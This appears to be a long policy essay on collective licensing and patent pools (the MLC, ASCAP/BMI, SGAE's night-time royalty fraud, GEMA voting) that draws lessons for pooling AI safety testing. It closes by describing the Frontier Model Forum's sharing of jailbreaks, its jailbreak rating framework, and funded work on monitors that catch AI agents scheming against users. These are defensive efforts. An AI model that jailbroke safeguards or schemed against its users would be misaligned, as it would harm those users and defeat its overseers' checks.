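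The Register's powers in a review are also narrow. As The MLC (2026) points out, she cannot change the MLC's governance or the royalty rates. She can decline to renew the designation, but another body would then have to take over tens of millions of song records and win the backing of the large publishers. This makes non-renewal hard to carry out, and the MLC's managers presumably know it. The next review starts in January 2029, only two and a half years after the first one ended.

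The Register's position has been insecure. Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now* reports that the Trump administration tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the current Register, and that in 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while she contests the dismissal. Because the Register can end a body's designation, that body can be no more independent than the Register.

### Spotify and the price of a bundle

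The MLC can sue services that underpay, and its largest dispute is about the bundle rule from the 2022 settlement. In March 2024 Spotify reclassified its US Premium subscription as a bundle because it now included 15 hours of audiobooks a month. The MLC sued that May, alleging that the change had cut the revenue that Spotify's royalty calculations used by almost 50% (Burnson, Carman and Blumberg, 2024). For a $10.99 subscription, that would leave about $5.50 for the calculation.

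Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case in January 2025. She held that the rules were unambiguous and that audiobooks had "more than token value", all that a bundle required. The MLC then filed an amended complaint, which accepts for now that Premium is a bundle but disputes how Spotify values the audiobook part. On 1 September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal her earlier ruling before the rest of the case ends, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026). She also struck out Spotify's defence that the MLC had acted unfairly by singling it out. The amount Spotify owes is still undecided.

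Robert Levine estimates in a column that Spotify has kept $592 million through the change over about two and a half years. *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026) summarises the column. A major royalty case due to begin in February 2027 could decide whether Spotify keeps the advantage.

Days before the January 2025 ruling, Universal, the largest music company, announced a direct licence with Spotify that set its own terms for bundles, according to Hypebot's *MLC Spotify lawsuit dismissed, bundled royalties unchanged*. Universal could probably negotiate above the legal rate, which is usually the ceiling, because it also owns recordings, and no compulsory licence lets Spotify offer those on demand. An independent songwriter with no recordings to withhold has to accept the legal rate and any interpretation of it that Spotify's lawyers can establish.

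### Hold-outs against lobbying

Supporters argue that compulsory licences prevent hold-outs. Suppose a new service would be worth $10 million with ten publishers' songs and nothing if any one publisher were missing. If nine settle for $500,000 each, the tenth can demand up to $5.5 million, so each would like to be the last to sign. A compulsory licence removes that power. But the example depends on the service needing every publisher. If it would still be worth $9.8 million without the tenth, that publisher could ask for no more than $200,000.

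Experience abroad suggests that hold-outs are a manageable problem. Several countries copied the American mechanical licence, and Peters told Congress in 2004 that all of them except Australia had since abolished it. She wanted the United States to do the same and let voluntary societies modelled on ASCAP and BMI take over. ASCAP and BMI are less persuasive examples than the foreign countries, because court settlements already stop both societies from holding out.

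A better justification for compulsion is that some owners are missing. A voluntary society cannot license a song for someone who never joined, but the MLC can collect the money first and look for the owner afterwards. Even this problem may not require a full compulsory licence, because some countries use extended collective licences, in which a society's agreement also covers non-members under certain conditions. Schovsbo describes these as a hybrid of law and contract.

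The case against compulsory licences is that they replace private bargaining with political bargaining, and the American record mostly supports this on price. The two-cent rate came from a deal between trade groups and was still in force after nearly everyone who made it had died. The bundle rule came from another such deal, and the publishers who accepted it have been fighting its consequences since 2024. But private bargaining had faults too, and it produced Aeolian's exclusive contracts. The compulsory licence has been good at giving users access to music but bad at paying for it, so the strongest case is for compelling access while keeping the price easy to change.

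In AI safety, the hold-out would be a developer that refuses to let anyone examine its models, as California's voluntary scheme allows. A law could make the examination compulsory, but someone would have to decide what it must include. If legislators wrote the tests into the statute, the tests could become outdated within a year or two, far faster than the two-cent royalty did. Legislators could instead let an expert body revise the tests on a fixed schedule, much as the Copyright Royalty Board revises rates. Developers would lobby that body, and those with the most lawyers and technical staff would have the best chance of shaping the tests that their smaller competitors also had to pass.

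## How did collective licensing protect established firms?

Suppose a radio station could buy two catalogues of songs. Either one alone would be worth $10,000 a year to the station, but both together would be worth only $12,000, because listeners rarely care which catalogue a song comes from. If the owners compete, neither can charge more than the $2,000 of value its catalogue adds once the station has the other, so the station pays at most $4,000 for both. A society that sells the two as one package can charge up to $12,000.

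A blanket fee also makes it hard for a newcomer to compete on price. If the station paid $5 for each play of a well-known song, it would save $4 by playing an unknown songwriter's song for $1. Under a blanket licence, another well-known song costs nothing extra, so the unknown song costs $1 more. A new society has a similar problem, because a station can't drop its old licence until it can do without every song the licence covers. The American Hotel & Lodging Association told the U.S. Copyright Office that established societies don't accept that their licences lose value when a new society appears. AI developers that paid a consortium a flat fee for all their safety evaluations would likewise have little reason to try a cheaper outside evaluator.

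Exclusive contracts shut out competitors more directly. If songwriters give one society the sole right to license their work, users cannot get a license directly from the songwriters, and a rival society cannot license that work. Societies can also agree not to operate in each other's countries.

### The broadcasters start their own society

ASCAP had all of these advantages in the 1930s. It held exclusive rights from its members and offered only a blanket licence. The Justice Department had been investigating complaints about it since the 1920s and filed a case against it in 1934. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the government had the trial paused midway and never resumed it.

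In 1939 broadcasters, with CBS among the leaders, founded BMI as a nonprofit that they owned themselves. ASCAP's radio contracts expired at the end of 1940, and it wanted a large increase in fees. On 1 January 1941 the big networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs. They played BMI's new catalogue and out-of-copyright music instead, including a great deal of Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair". By the autumn ASCAP had settled for much less than it had demanded.

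The boycott showed that a dominant society can lose, but few newcomers could copy BMI. Its customers had built it and were willing to go without most popular music for ten months. A group of bars could hardly have done the same. BMI then sold blanket licences too. By 1979 ASCAP had three million compositions and BMI had one million, together covering almost every American song in copyright.

The government's 1941 lawsuits against both societies ended in settlements known as consent decrees. A 1950 version still largely governed ASCAP in 1979. It barred ASCAP from taking exclusive rights from its members and required it to offer a licence for individual programmes as well as the blanket licence, at a price that gave users a genuine choice between the two. If a user and ASCAP could not agree on a fee within 60 days, the user could go to the rate court, where ASCAP had to prove that its proposed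 fee was reasonable.

Cinemas helped bring about the 1950 changes. ASCAP had forbidden its members to sell film producers the performing rights along with the right to record a song on a soundtrack, so every cinema needed an ASCAP licence for music already in the film. Cinemas won in court in 1948, and a competitive market for film performance rights developed soon after blanket licensing ended for cinemas. This is good evidence that ASCAP's restriction, not the cost of making deals, had prevented competition. It may not apply as well to radio, because film producers choose music months in advance, while a disc jockey may choose a song seconds before playing it.

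### Why a blanket licence was not automatically illegal

CBS broadcast about 7,500 network programmes a year, and many had little or no music. In December 1969 the president of its television network asked ASCAP and BMI for a licence that charged only for the music CBS used. Each society replied that it would treat the letter as an application under its consent decree, but neither decree provided for such a licence. CBS sued, arguing that songwriters who should have been competing were fixing a price together.

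Under American antitrust law, some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", by deciding whether they unreasonably restrain competition. The trial court dismissed CBS's case after an eight-week trial, but an appeals court then held that the blanket licence was price-fixing and illegal per se.

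In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one. The majority accepted that ASCAP's members set a price together, but said they were also creating something no songwriter could sell alone. A blanket licence gives immediate access to millions of songs and protection from lawsuits over any of them, and somebody has to set its price. The majority also gave weight to the decrees, which already restrained the societies, and to Congress's use of blanket licences in the 1976 Copyright Act.

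The trial court had found that nothing in law or in practice stopped CBS from buying rights directly from songwriters and publishers, so the network could leave ASCAP if it charged too much. This option limits what a society can charge but does not force it down to a competitive price. CBS would have needed between 4,000 and 8,000 separate licences a year. If each cost $500 to arrange, an invented figure, arranging them all would cost $2 million to $4 million a year. A society could charge up to that much more than the songwriters would and still keep the network as a customer.

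Justice Stevens, the dissenter, agreed that blanket licences were not illegal per se but thought that refusing to sell anything smaller was unreasonable. ASCAP had refused NBC's request to license 2,217 particular songs. Stevens also read the trial court's findings differently, as showing that CBS would need up to a year to arrange direct licences while still paying millions of dollars for the blanket licence. No network had tried to do this, and a smaller buyer would find it harder. He also pointed out that ASCAP already paid songwriters according to how often their music was used, so it could presumably charge users that way too.

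The majority had decided only that a court must weigh the effects before ruling the licence unlawful. CBS lost in the appeals court in 1980 because it had not shown that direct licensing was unrealistic. Stevens had the better economic argument about newcomers, since the right to license songs directly does little for a songwriter if the blanket fee has already removed the buyer's reason to do so.

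### National monopolies in Europe

European societies rarely competed with one another. Most countries had one society for songwriters. The societies signed contracts that let each license the others' songs, usually only in its own country, so a broadcaster that wanted to cover several countries by satellite or online had to get permission from a society in each. The contracts followed a model from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies.

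On 16 July 2008 the European Commission ruled that 24 of these societies had broken competition law. It objected to clauses that stopped songwriters from joining a foreign society or gave each society exclusive rights in its own country. It also found that the societies had coordinated to keep every licence for satellite, cable and internet use within national borders. The Commission imposed no fines but ordered the societies to end these practices.

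On 12 April 2013, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's finding of coordination for most of the societies but left its rulings on membership and exclusivity in place. The societies had argued that each had its own reason to rely on a local partner, because somebody nearby has to watch for unlicensed use and take offenders to court. The Court held that the Commission had not proved they were acting together. The monitoring costs that justify a collecting society can therefore also make it hard to prove that societies have agreed not to compete.

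### How well did the remedies work?

The decrees rely mainly on non-exclusive rights, which let users bypass a society and license directly from rights holders, and on the rate court, which protects users who can't. Direct deals have been rare. The television networks took blanket licences from the 1940s, and CBS asked for an alternative only when it was about to sue.

Pandora, an online radio service, tested both remedies. It could not agree with ASCAP on a fee for 2011 to 2015. ASCAP wanted 1.85% of revenue for the first two years, 2.5% for the third and 3% for the last two, while Pandora offered 1.7% throughout. In March 2014 Judge Denise Cote set the rate at 1.85% for all five years. On revenue of $1 billion in either of the last two years, Pandora would owe $18.5 million instead of the $30 million ASCAP wanted.

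ASCAP had relied on higher rates that Sony and Universal had obtained directly from Pandora. Cote gave those deals little weight because she found that both publishers had used their market power to get them. Direct licensing doesn't produce a competitive price if the licensee needs the owner's catalog nearly as much as it needs the society's.

Fourteen months later Judge Louis Stanton, in the same court, set Pandora's rate for BMI at 2.5%. He treated recent direct deals as good evidence of the market price. His rate was 35% higher than Cote's, so the rate depended heavily on which deals each judge accepted as evidence. Still, the rate court protected a new kind of user, since neither society could refuse to license Pandora or force it to choose between an unaffordable fee and playing no music.

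The decrees do less to help new societies, and they may have encouraged some as a way to avoid regulation. SESAC and Global Music Rights have no decree, so a songwriter who moves to one of them escapes the rate court. In 2015 the U.S. Copyright Office warned that this difference could invite "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing a society to avoid the rules on the others. ASCAP says that users have to pay these competitors what their catalogues are worth to them, because the competitors don't have to license everyone. That strengthens the broadcasters' complaint that new societies bring more bills but no additional music.

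Neither decree has an end date, according to MusicRow's *Justice Department Opens Formal Review of Longstanding Consent Decrees* (2019). The Justice Department finished a review in 2016 without proposing changes and began another in 2019. It closed that one in January 2021 without acting, as MusicRow's *Music Industry Responds to DOJ Consent Decree Review Ending Without Action* (2021) reported.

Three members of Congress asked the US Copyright Office in September 2024 to examine the growing number of societies and how they distribute their fees. The Office opened its inquiry on 10 February 2025 and received more than 5,000 comments, of which over 4,865 were nearly identical. Its reply to Congress on 20 November 2025 summarised the comments and made no new recommendations, and the Office had listed no further step by September 2026. It generally left antitrust law out of the inquiry and repeated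 its long-standing dislike of compulsory licences. Users got part of what they wanted when SESAC and Global Music Rights agreed to add their data to Songview, the song database that ASCAP and BMI share.

### Do patent pools slow down invention?

Nobody can easily measure whether ASCAP led to fewer or worse songs. Patents are easier to count, so economists have used patent pools to study what happens to new work after owners combine their rights.

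The first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. It covered machines that made a lockstitch, which is stronger than the older chain stitch. The pool reduced the fees for nine patents that a manufacturer needed to build an up-to-date machine, but outsiders paid more than members and faced a greater risk of being sued. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that the pool appeared to discourage patenting and innovation, especially among its members. They also found that technical progress, measured in stitches per minute, slowed while the pool was active.

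Inventors turned to the chain stitch. Between 1857 and 1867, 35 new firms entered the market with chain-stitch machines and 18 with lockstitch machines. After the pool dissolved, only one of 24 new firms used the chain stitch. The table gives patents per year, calculated from the study's counts.

| Period | Chain stitch | Lockstitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1845–1856, before the pool | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1857–1867, pool active | 12.9 | 11.2 |
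| 1868–1876, pool active | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| 1877–1885, after the pool | 3.4 | 21.3 |

Merges (2015) accepted that the pool had diverted research but doubted that it had harmed consumers. He noted that 53 firms entered while the pool existed and only 24 afterwards, and that lockstitch patenting recovered before the pool ended. Neither point is conclusive. Sewing machines were a young and growing industry, which would have attracted new firms anyway. The pool's patent on the lockstitch expired in 1867, so much of the recovery came after the main barrier had gone. Merges argues more convincingly that a single owner of the same patents might also have driven inventors elsewhere.

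A study of one industry can't separate the effects of a pool from other changes at the time, so the same economists then studied 20 industries. During the New Deal, the US government tolerated agreements between competitors that it would normally have challenged, and pools formed in industries from Phillips screws to furniture slip covers. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) uses 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 to compare 433 narrow technical categories that contained pooled patents with 828 closely related categories that did not.

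Patent applications in the pooled categories fell from 2.54 a year to 2.40 after the pools formed, while applications in the related categories rose from 2.70 to 2.94. If applications in the pooled categories would otherwise have risen by the same 0.24, the pools reduced them by 0.38 a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected both groups equally. With further controls, the study found that each additional pooled patent in a category reduced applications by about 14%. The estimated reduction was 11% when patents were weighted by citations from later patents, and roughly 9% with a statistical method better suited to small counts.

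Patent applications fell by 56% in categories where a pool had combined patents from different firms, but the study found no significant change where one firm owned all the pooled patents. This suggests that the loss of competition caused the decline. However, the result depends on only 38 categories, and the firms had chosen which patents to pool.

Outsiders filed about 97% of the applications, so the pools must have affected more than their members' own research. Court records suggest that some pools did this by suing competitors and others by dividing up markets. Two makers of furniture slip covers sued a competitor nine days after forming their pool and had sued four by 1941. Bendix, an American maker of aircraft instruments, agreed not to sell its carburettors in Europe, and four European firms agreed to stay out of the United States and Canada.

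Colour film is an example that doesn't rely on patent counts. In the early 1930s Technicolor dominated the market with a bulky camera that ran three strips of film at once. Both Technicolor and Eastman Kodak were trying to develop a cheaper single-strip film. After they pooled their patents in 1934, Kodak agreed not to process single-strip film commercially in the wide format that studios used, and progress slowed. Court settlements opened the patents to others in 1948 and 1950, and Kodak introduced a single-strip film suitable for professional use in 1950. The share of American films made in colour rose from 20% that year to 58% in 1954. Competition from television also gave studios a reason to adopt colour, so the end of the pool can't explain the whole increase.

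These pools formed when antitrust enforcement was weak, and modern pools operate under stricter rules. Since the late 1990s, American authorities have expected a pool to include only patents that a product needs and that don't compete with each other. The pool must license everyone on the same terms, and independent experts check the patents. Members also remain free to license their own patents separately. *Public Policy toward Patent Pools* argues that this freedom answers many of the competition concerns. If two pooled patents are substitutes, either owner can undercut the pool, but a manufacturer that needs both and licenses one separately still needs a license for the other.

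*Collaborative Promotion of Technology Standards and the Impact on Innovation, Industry Structure* (Vakili, 2016) examines seven major pools formed under these rules between 1997 and 2004. On average, the pools increased later innovation based on the pooled technology by about 14%. New specialist firms also gained ground on companies expanding from other industries. These findings rely on an estimate, based on comparable technologies, of what would have happened without the pools.

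The older pools reduced patenting and these seven increased it, as one would expect if the rules work. But technology also changed between the 1930s and the 1990s, and earlier research found that patenting by members and licensees declined after the DVD pools formed, even though those pools followed the new rules.

For AI safety, the difference between necessary and competing patents may matter more than the averages. Developers that shared a format for reporting dangerous incidents would be pooling something they all need. But if they merged rival tests for the same danger into one approved test, evaluators would have less reason to invent a better one.

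*The Effect of Patent Pools on Patenting and Innovation* (Baron and Pohlmann, 2015), a larger study of modern pools, examined 50 attempts to launch a pool, including some that failed. Patenting rose after the early pools were announced, mainly among firms that later joined, but there was no significant effect once patents were weighted by citations. This is a reason not to judge pools by patent counts alone. Where a pool divides royalties by patent count, a firm can increase its share by filing more patents, even for minor inventions. An AI consortium that paid evaluators for each test they contributed would give them the same reason to produce many trivial tests.

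## Who controlled the collecting societies, and who lost by it?

Firms may file extra patents when a pool pays per patent, and songwriters and publishers respond similarly to payment rules. Some of them also write their collecting society's payment rules. Any way of dividing the income pays some members more than others, and several European societies give the most say to the members who already earn the most.

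### Who gets a vote?

Members of the Dutch music society Buma/Stemra can lose the right to vote if they earn less than €14,680 over five years, or about €245 a month, according to the society's *General Members' Meeting*.

GEMA, the German music society, has full members and associates. Writers and publishers have to earn a certain amount over several years to become full members, and few do, according to GEMA's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht mit Transparenzbericht 2024*.

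| Group, end of 2024 | Members | Full members | Share with full membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composers and lyricists | 88,023 | 4,289 | 4.9% |
| Publishers | 4,987 | 608 | 12.2% |
| Heirs and other successors | 5,095 | 21 | 0.4% |
| Total | 98,105 | 4,918 | 5.0% |

Because income decides who qualifies, this 5% almost certainly also receives far more than 5% of the royalties. The other 93,187 members, the associates, elect delegates to represent them at the general assembly. Under the rules in GEMA's *Wir sind Eure Delegierten*, delegates who become full members must step down, so the associates lose their most successful representatives.

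Austria's society, AKM, lets its delegates vote only on some matters, such as the terms of members' contracts. Most other decisions need a tenth of the full members to be present or represented, and a majority of the votes, according to AKM's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026). In a society with 1,000 full members, 51 votes could be enough. Changing the statutes takes two-thirds of the votes among lyricists, composers and publishers separately, so just over a third of the publishers' votes can block a change that every songwriter wants.

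A veto can also protect writers. Kretschmer's *Access and Reward in the Information Society* describes societies in which authors and publishers must both agree before the rules on membership or payment can change. When he wrote in 2007, GEMA, despite its small electorate, paid writers 70% of performance royalties and publishers 30%, while Britain's PRS split them equally.

### Payments that members can't check

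Members with a vote still need to understand what they are voting on. According to Musik der Zeit (2025), GEMA supports particular kinds of music by giving each work between 12 and 2,400 points. Each year it divides the available money by the total number of points to set the value of a point. In the 2025 distribution, a point for serious music was worth €0.54352135, so 12 points came to €6.52 and 2,400 points to €1,304. Composers can multiply their own points by that figure, but to check it they would also need everyone else's points. GEMA sets separate values for serious music and entertainment, which its committee finds increasingly hard to tell apart.

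Kretschmer found that societies treated decisions like these as internal matters and did not publicise them. A complicated formula gives an advantage to members who sit on the committees or can pay someone to study it, even if the formula itself is fair.

### Dividing money that nobody claims

A society can also divide unclaimed royalties by market share, as the Mechanical Licensing Collective plans to do.

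Suppose, using invented figures, that a society has $1 million of unclaimed royalties. Publishers A, B and C receive 50%, 30% and 15% of the royalties it can match, and a thousand independent songwriters share the other 5%. The publishers register their songs carefully, so the independents are owed 80% of the unclaimed money. The society could divide the money by market share at once, or it could first spend $100,000 of it on a search that would find the owners of $400,000. In this example, each group's share of that $400,000 is assumed to equal its share of the unclaimed money.

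| | Amount owed | Paid if divided at once | Paid if the society searches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher A | $50,000 | $500,000 | $270,000 |
| Publisher B | $50,000 | $300,000 | $170,000 |
| Publisher C | $100,000 | $150,000 | $115,000 |
| Independents | $800,000 | $50,000 | $345,000 |

Dividing the money immediately gives A $450,000 that belongs to other people. Searching for the owners would cost $100,000 and get $400,000 to them, but A would lose $230,000, and B and C would lose smaller amounts. If votes are allocated in proportion to royalties, A and B have 80% of them and can block the search, while the independents, who would gain $295,000 from it, have 5%.

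The result depends on who owns the unmatched songs. If the three publishers owned 95% of them, dividing by market share would be roughly fair and most of the search would be wasted. The society could estimate the publishers' share cheaply by tracing the owners of a random sample before it decided, but A has little reason to propose this.

Some owners can't claim the money collected for their work because they never joined the society. The musician Ainara Legardon complained in Argia, a Basque magazine, that Spain's society of authors and publishers, SGAE, charged users for music it didn't manage, including songs that their writers had released under free Creative Commons licences. To collect the money, those writers would have had to join SGAE, which didn't accept such licences.

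### Night-time television in Spain

SGAE also had a much larger problem, which its critics called "the Wheel". Some members made small changes to old songs and registered them as new work, under their own names or those of relatives. They then paid producers at television channels to broadcast the music late at night, according to court documents described in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2020). The members often listed the channel as the song's publisher, so the channel could recover part of the fee it had paid SGAE, at the expense of other songwriters.

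The scheme worked because SGAE paid so much for music that few people heard. Suppose a channel pays €1 million a year and the society divides it by minutes of music. A night-time programme with 70% of the music and 1% of the viewers would earn €700,000. Dividing the money by audience would reduce that to €10,000.

I chose those proportions to match a figure in the Spanish press.

El País reported that the Wheel took 70% of SGAE's television income for barely 1% of the audience, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Major publishers request to remove catalogs from Spanish society SGAE* (2018). The news site ALnavío gave a lower figure, reporting that everyone in the night-time music business together received more than 40% of recent payments. The investigating judge, Ismael Moreno, thought the suspected fraud had probably earned its organisers about €100 million between 2006 and 2011. Police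 searched SGAE and several regional broadcasters in June 2017 and arrested 18 people, according to El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE*. By February 2020 the judge was investigating the role of 14 channels.

A collecting society strong enough to stop its customers from cheating may also be strong enough to mistreat them. SGAE had already given Antena 3 and Telecinco discounts only if they limited their use of songs they controlled as publishers. Some SGAE members complained to the competition authority in 2013. CNMC's *Resolución Expediente S/0466/13 SGAE Autores* (2015) shows that the authority's investigators thought the condition could be an abuse of SGAE's dominant position, and SGAE offered commitments to settle the matter.

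Control of SGAE's board then changed. In late 2017 SGAE reportedly removed representatives of Warner/Chappell, Peer Music and EMI Songs for exceeding their term limits, which the companies disputed. Reid (2018) reports that publishers with ties to Spanish television stations took their seats, and that the courts rejected the companies' appeal. CISAC, the societies' international confederation, found that SGAE had broken many of CISAC's professional rules. According to *CISAC responds to latest call for action against Spanish collecting society* (Cooke, 2018), SGAE rejected the publishers' complaints and cited Spanish court rulings in its favour.

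The publishers' trade body said the scheme harmed most Spanish authors and every foreign one. In this case the largest international publishers also lost. Warner/Chappell's head in Spain said its songs received about 1% of the television money. But the big publishers, unlike a single Spanish songwriter, could threaten to leave. In mid-2018, companies with nearly 60% of Spain's broadcast music rights asked to withdraw them.

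SGAE was slow to reform. New statutes won 58% of its members' votes but needed 66%. On 30 May 2019 CISAC expelled SGAE for a year, citing unfair payment practices and discrimination between rights holders, though CISAC (2019) acknowledged that SGAE's new president had proposed welcome changes. CISAC renewed the expulsion in May 2020. According to Legrand (2020), SGAE then called the first election in its history in which all members could vote.

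CISAC readmitted SGAE in March 2021. Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish authors’ society SGAE re-admitted to CISAC following reforms* lists the changes, which included a code on conflicts of interest and a 20% cap on royalties for night-time music. The cap is still generous, since music that reaches 1% of the audience could earn up to 20% of the royalties.

### The publishers' half at VG WORT

VG WORT collects money for German writers of books and articles, much of it from levies on copiers and other devices. For years it passed a fixed share to publishers, which it disclosed in its distribution plan. Martin Vogel, an author and copyright specialist, argued that the money belonged to the writers.

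In April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed with him, holding that VG WORT could not pay publishers a flat share of, in principle, half its income. A society may pay only rights holders, and publishers could claim the money only if authors had validly transferred their claims to them. VG WORT's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* reports income of €60.52 million from the copying of texts that year, so half would be about €30 million.

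Publishers went to the legislature and recovered part of what they had lost. Since 2021, German law has again allowed them to share in the levies. At least two-thirds goes to authors unless the society adopts a different split, so its voting rules still matter.

### The case for unequal votes

Societies have a good reason not to give every member an equal vote. GEMA admitted 5,460 new members in 2024, more than its total number of full members. With equal votes, one year's newcomers could rewrite the rules governing income they had done little to earn. Someone could also enrol friends to help vote such changes through.

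Weighting votes by royalty income works less well when that income is suspect, because a member who diverts royalties also gains votes that can be used to protect the diversion.

In their defence, the societies also help small members. Kretschmer explained that large owners' works are easier to monitor, so these owners in effect subsidise the rest. CISAC's guidelines allowed societies to put up to 10% of licence fees into social and cultural funds. Kretschmer thought that writers earned more through societies than they would by bargaining alone, although he admitted that nobody can observe the market price where there is no market.

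Schovsbo separates this cultural argument from the one about transaction costs. If a society works more like a union, protecting weaker authors is valuable in itself, even when cheaper ways to make deals appear. But a grant to a struggling composer and a favour to a board member's friend both take money from the members whose songs earned it. Publishing the criteria and a list of recipients would help outsiders tell grants from favours.

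### The European Union's 2014 directive

Kretschmer warned that societies tended to become "self-serving bureaucracies sheltered from competition". To prevent this, the EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management gave members more power to leave, vote and inspect the accounts. Member states had until April 2016 to put it into national law.

Songwriters can now choose a society anywhere in the EU and decide which rights it will manage and in which countries. They can withdraw those rights with no more than six months' notice. Spain also limits the first contract to three years, renewable one year at a time.

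Societies must admit members by objective and non-discriminatory criteria and hold a general assembly at least once a year. The assembly approves the rules on payments and deductions and appoints the directors. Countries may let societies weight votes by income or length of membership if the result is fair and proportionate. Spain guarantees every member at least one vote and forbids any weighting that gives a small group a majority and stifles internal democracy.

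Each society must have a supervisory body that monitors the society's managers, who must declare their conflicts of interest every year. Public authorities must be able to punish violations. Spain also bars rights holders from the governing bodies if they belong to companies that use music, and it forbids members to share royalties with a user in return for unfair extra airtime. GEMA's statutes contain a similar ban on sharing royalties with users.

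Societies normally have to pay owners within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the money. If they can't find an owner within three years of the end of that year, the general assembly decides what to do with the money, although countries may restrict its use to purposes such as cultural funds. Without such a restriction, publishers A and B in the example could still vote to share out the $1 million.

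Each society must also publish an annual transparency report. VG WORT's *Transparenzbericht 2025*, for instance, covers its costs, its deductions and what the deductions are for. Members can use such figures to compare societies. GEMA's *Growth and economic stability* puts GEMA's costs at 14.1% of income in 2025, and CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025* puts SGAE's administration fee at 16.57%. On €10,000 of royalties, the difference is about €250, though the two societies have different customers. Cost figures would not have exposed the Wheel, because SGAE paid that money out as royalties.

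The directive has changed GEMA less than its wording might suggest. Full members made up 5.1% of the membership at the end of 2023 and 5.0% a year later, and membership classes based on income remain legal.

In Spain, enforcement has been weak and slow. In 2020 the culture ministry fined SGAE €100,000, a thousandth of the suspected proceeds of the fraud, for repeatedly failing to hand over information. Panorama Audiovisual (2020) says Spanish law treats this as a minor offence. The ministry had also issued a formal warning in 2018, which it closed in 2021, a few months after CISAC readmitted SGAE, according to SGAE's *Resumen anual*.

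Songwriters' freedom to choose their society has taken even longer to enforce. In 2017 the competition authority began investigating complaints from rival societies that SGAE made its members hand over all their rights. A court later left SGAE unpunished. The Supreme Court annulled that ruling only in the autumn of 2026 (Santos, 2026, *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE*), by which time rivals that needed SGAE's songwriters in 2017 had waited nine years.

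### Signs of capture

A small electorate is a reason to examine a society more closely, but it doesn't prove capture. A stronger sign is a customer with an interest on both sides of the deal, like the Spanish channels that paid for music and also collected royalties as its publishers. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it paid a consortium to test its models and owned part of the company that designed the tests.

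Another sign is a rule that benefits the people making a decision when others affected by it are absent. Unidentified songwriters can't object when a society divides their money, and members of the public would rarely attend a meeting about how strictly to test an AI model.

It took a lawsuit by one author to expose and correct the problems at VG WORT. At SGAE it took police searches, a threatened walkout by the largest publishers and expulsion by an international body, after a majority vote for reform had failed. If only outsiders bring a body's mistakes to light, it needs to give them its data and a right to complain, and someone other than its members must be able to change its rules.

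## What safety work do AI developers already share, and how much could pooling save?

AI developers already share some safety work, including warnings about attacks, money for building tests and, in 2025, access to each other's models for testing. No organisation yet examines every leading developer's models and gives the results to everyone who asks.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's *Our mission* describes a non-profit that member companies fund through fees and oversee through a board of their representatives. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six directors from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of the directors work in policy or external affairs. To join, a company must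 show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute.

The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium of AI developers. Its published work consists of passing information between members and writing guidance, and does not include examining their models. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which only members receive. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (techniques that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or tamper with a model; and findings about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

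Eleven months later the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing can save work because a jailbreak that one company's testers take weeks to find may work on five other companies' models. But the update has no figures for how many warnings members exchanged or how many attacks those warnings prevented, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

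Some of the sharing also protects revenue. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* cites a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used the Forum to exchange information about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so the companies can give a safety reason for sharing this information, but they would want to stop distillation anyway.

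The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) treats warning five competitors and reporting to a regulator as separate tools. It cautions that a mechanism that mixes them up may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. This is a fair point, but it limits what the Forum can offer a bank or an insurer, since neither receives the warnings.

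*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the Frontier Model Forum's newest product, a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone else could discover it. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they don't, each company will have to redo the ratings itself.

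### Paying for tests that anyone can use

The Frontier Model Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. A body that the developers control therefore now runs a fund for independent research. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. They include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. The remaining money will go to a narrower set of urgent projects.

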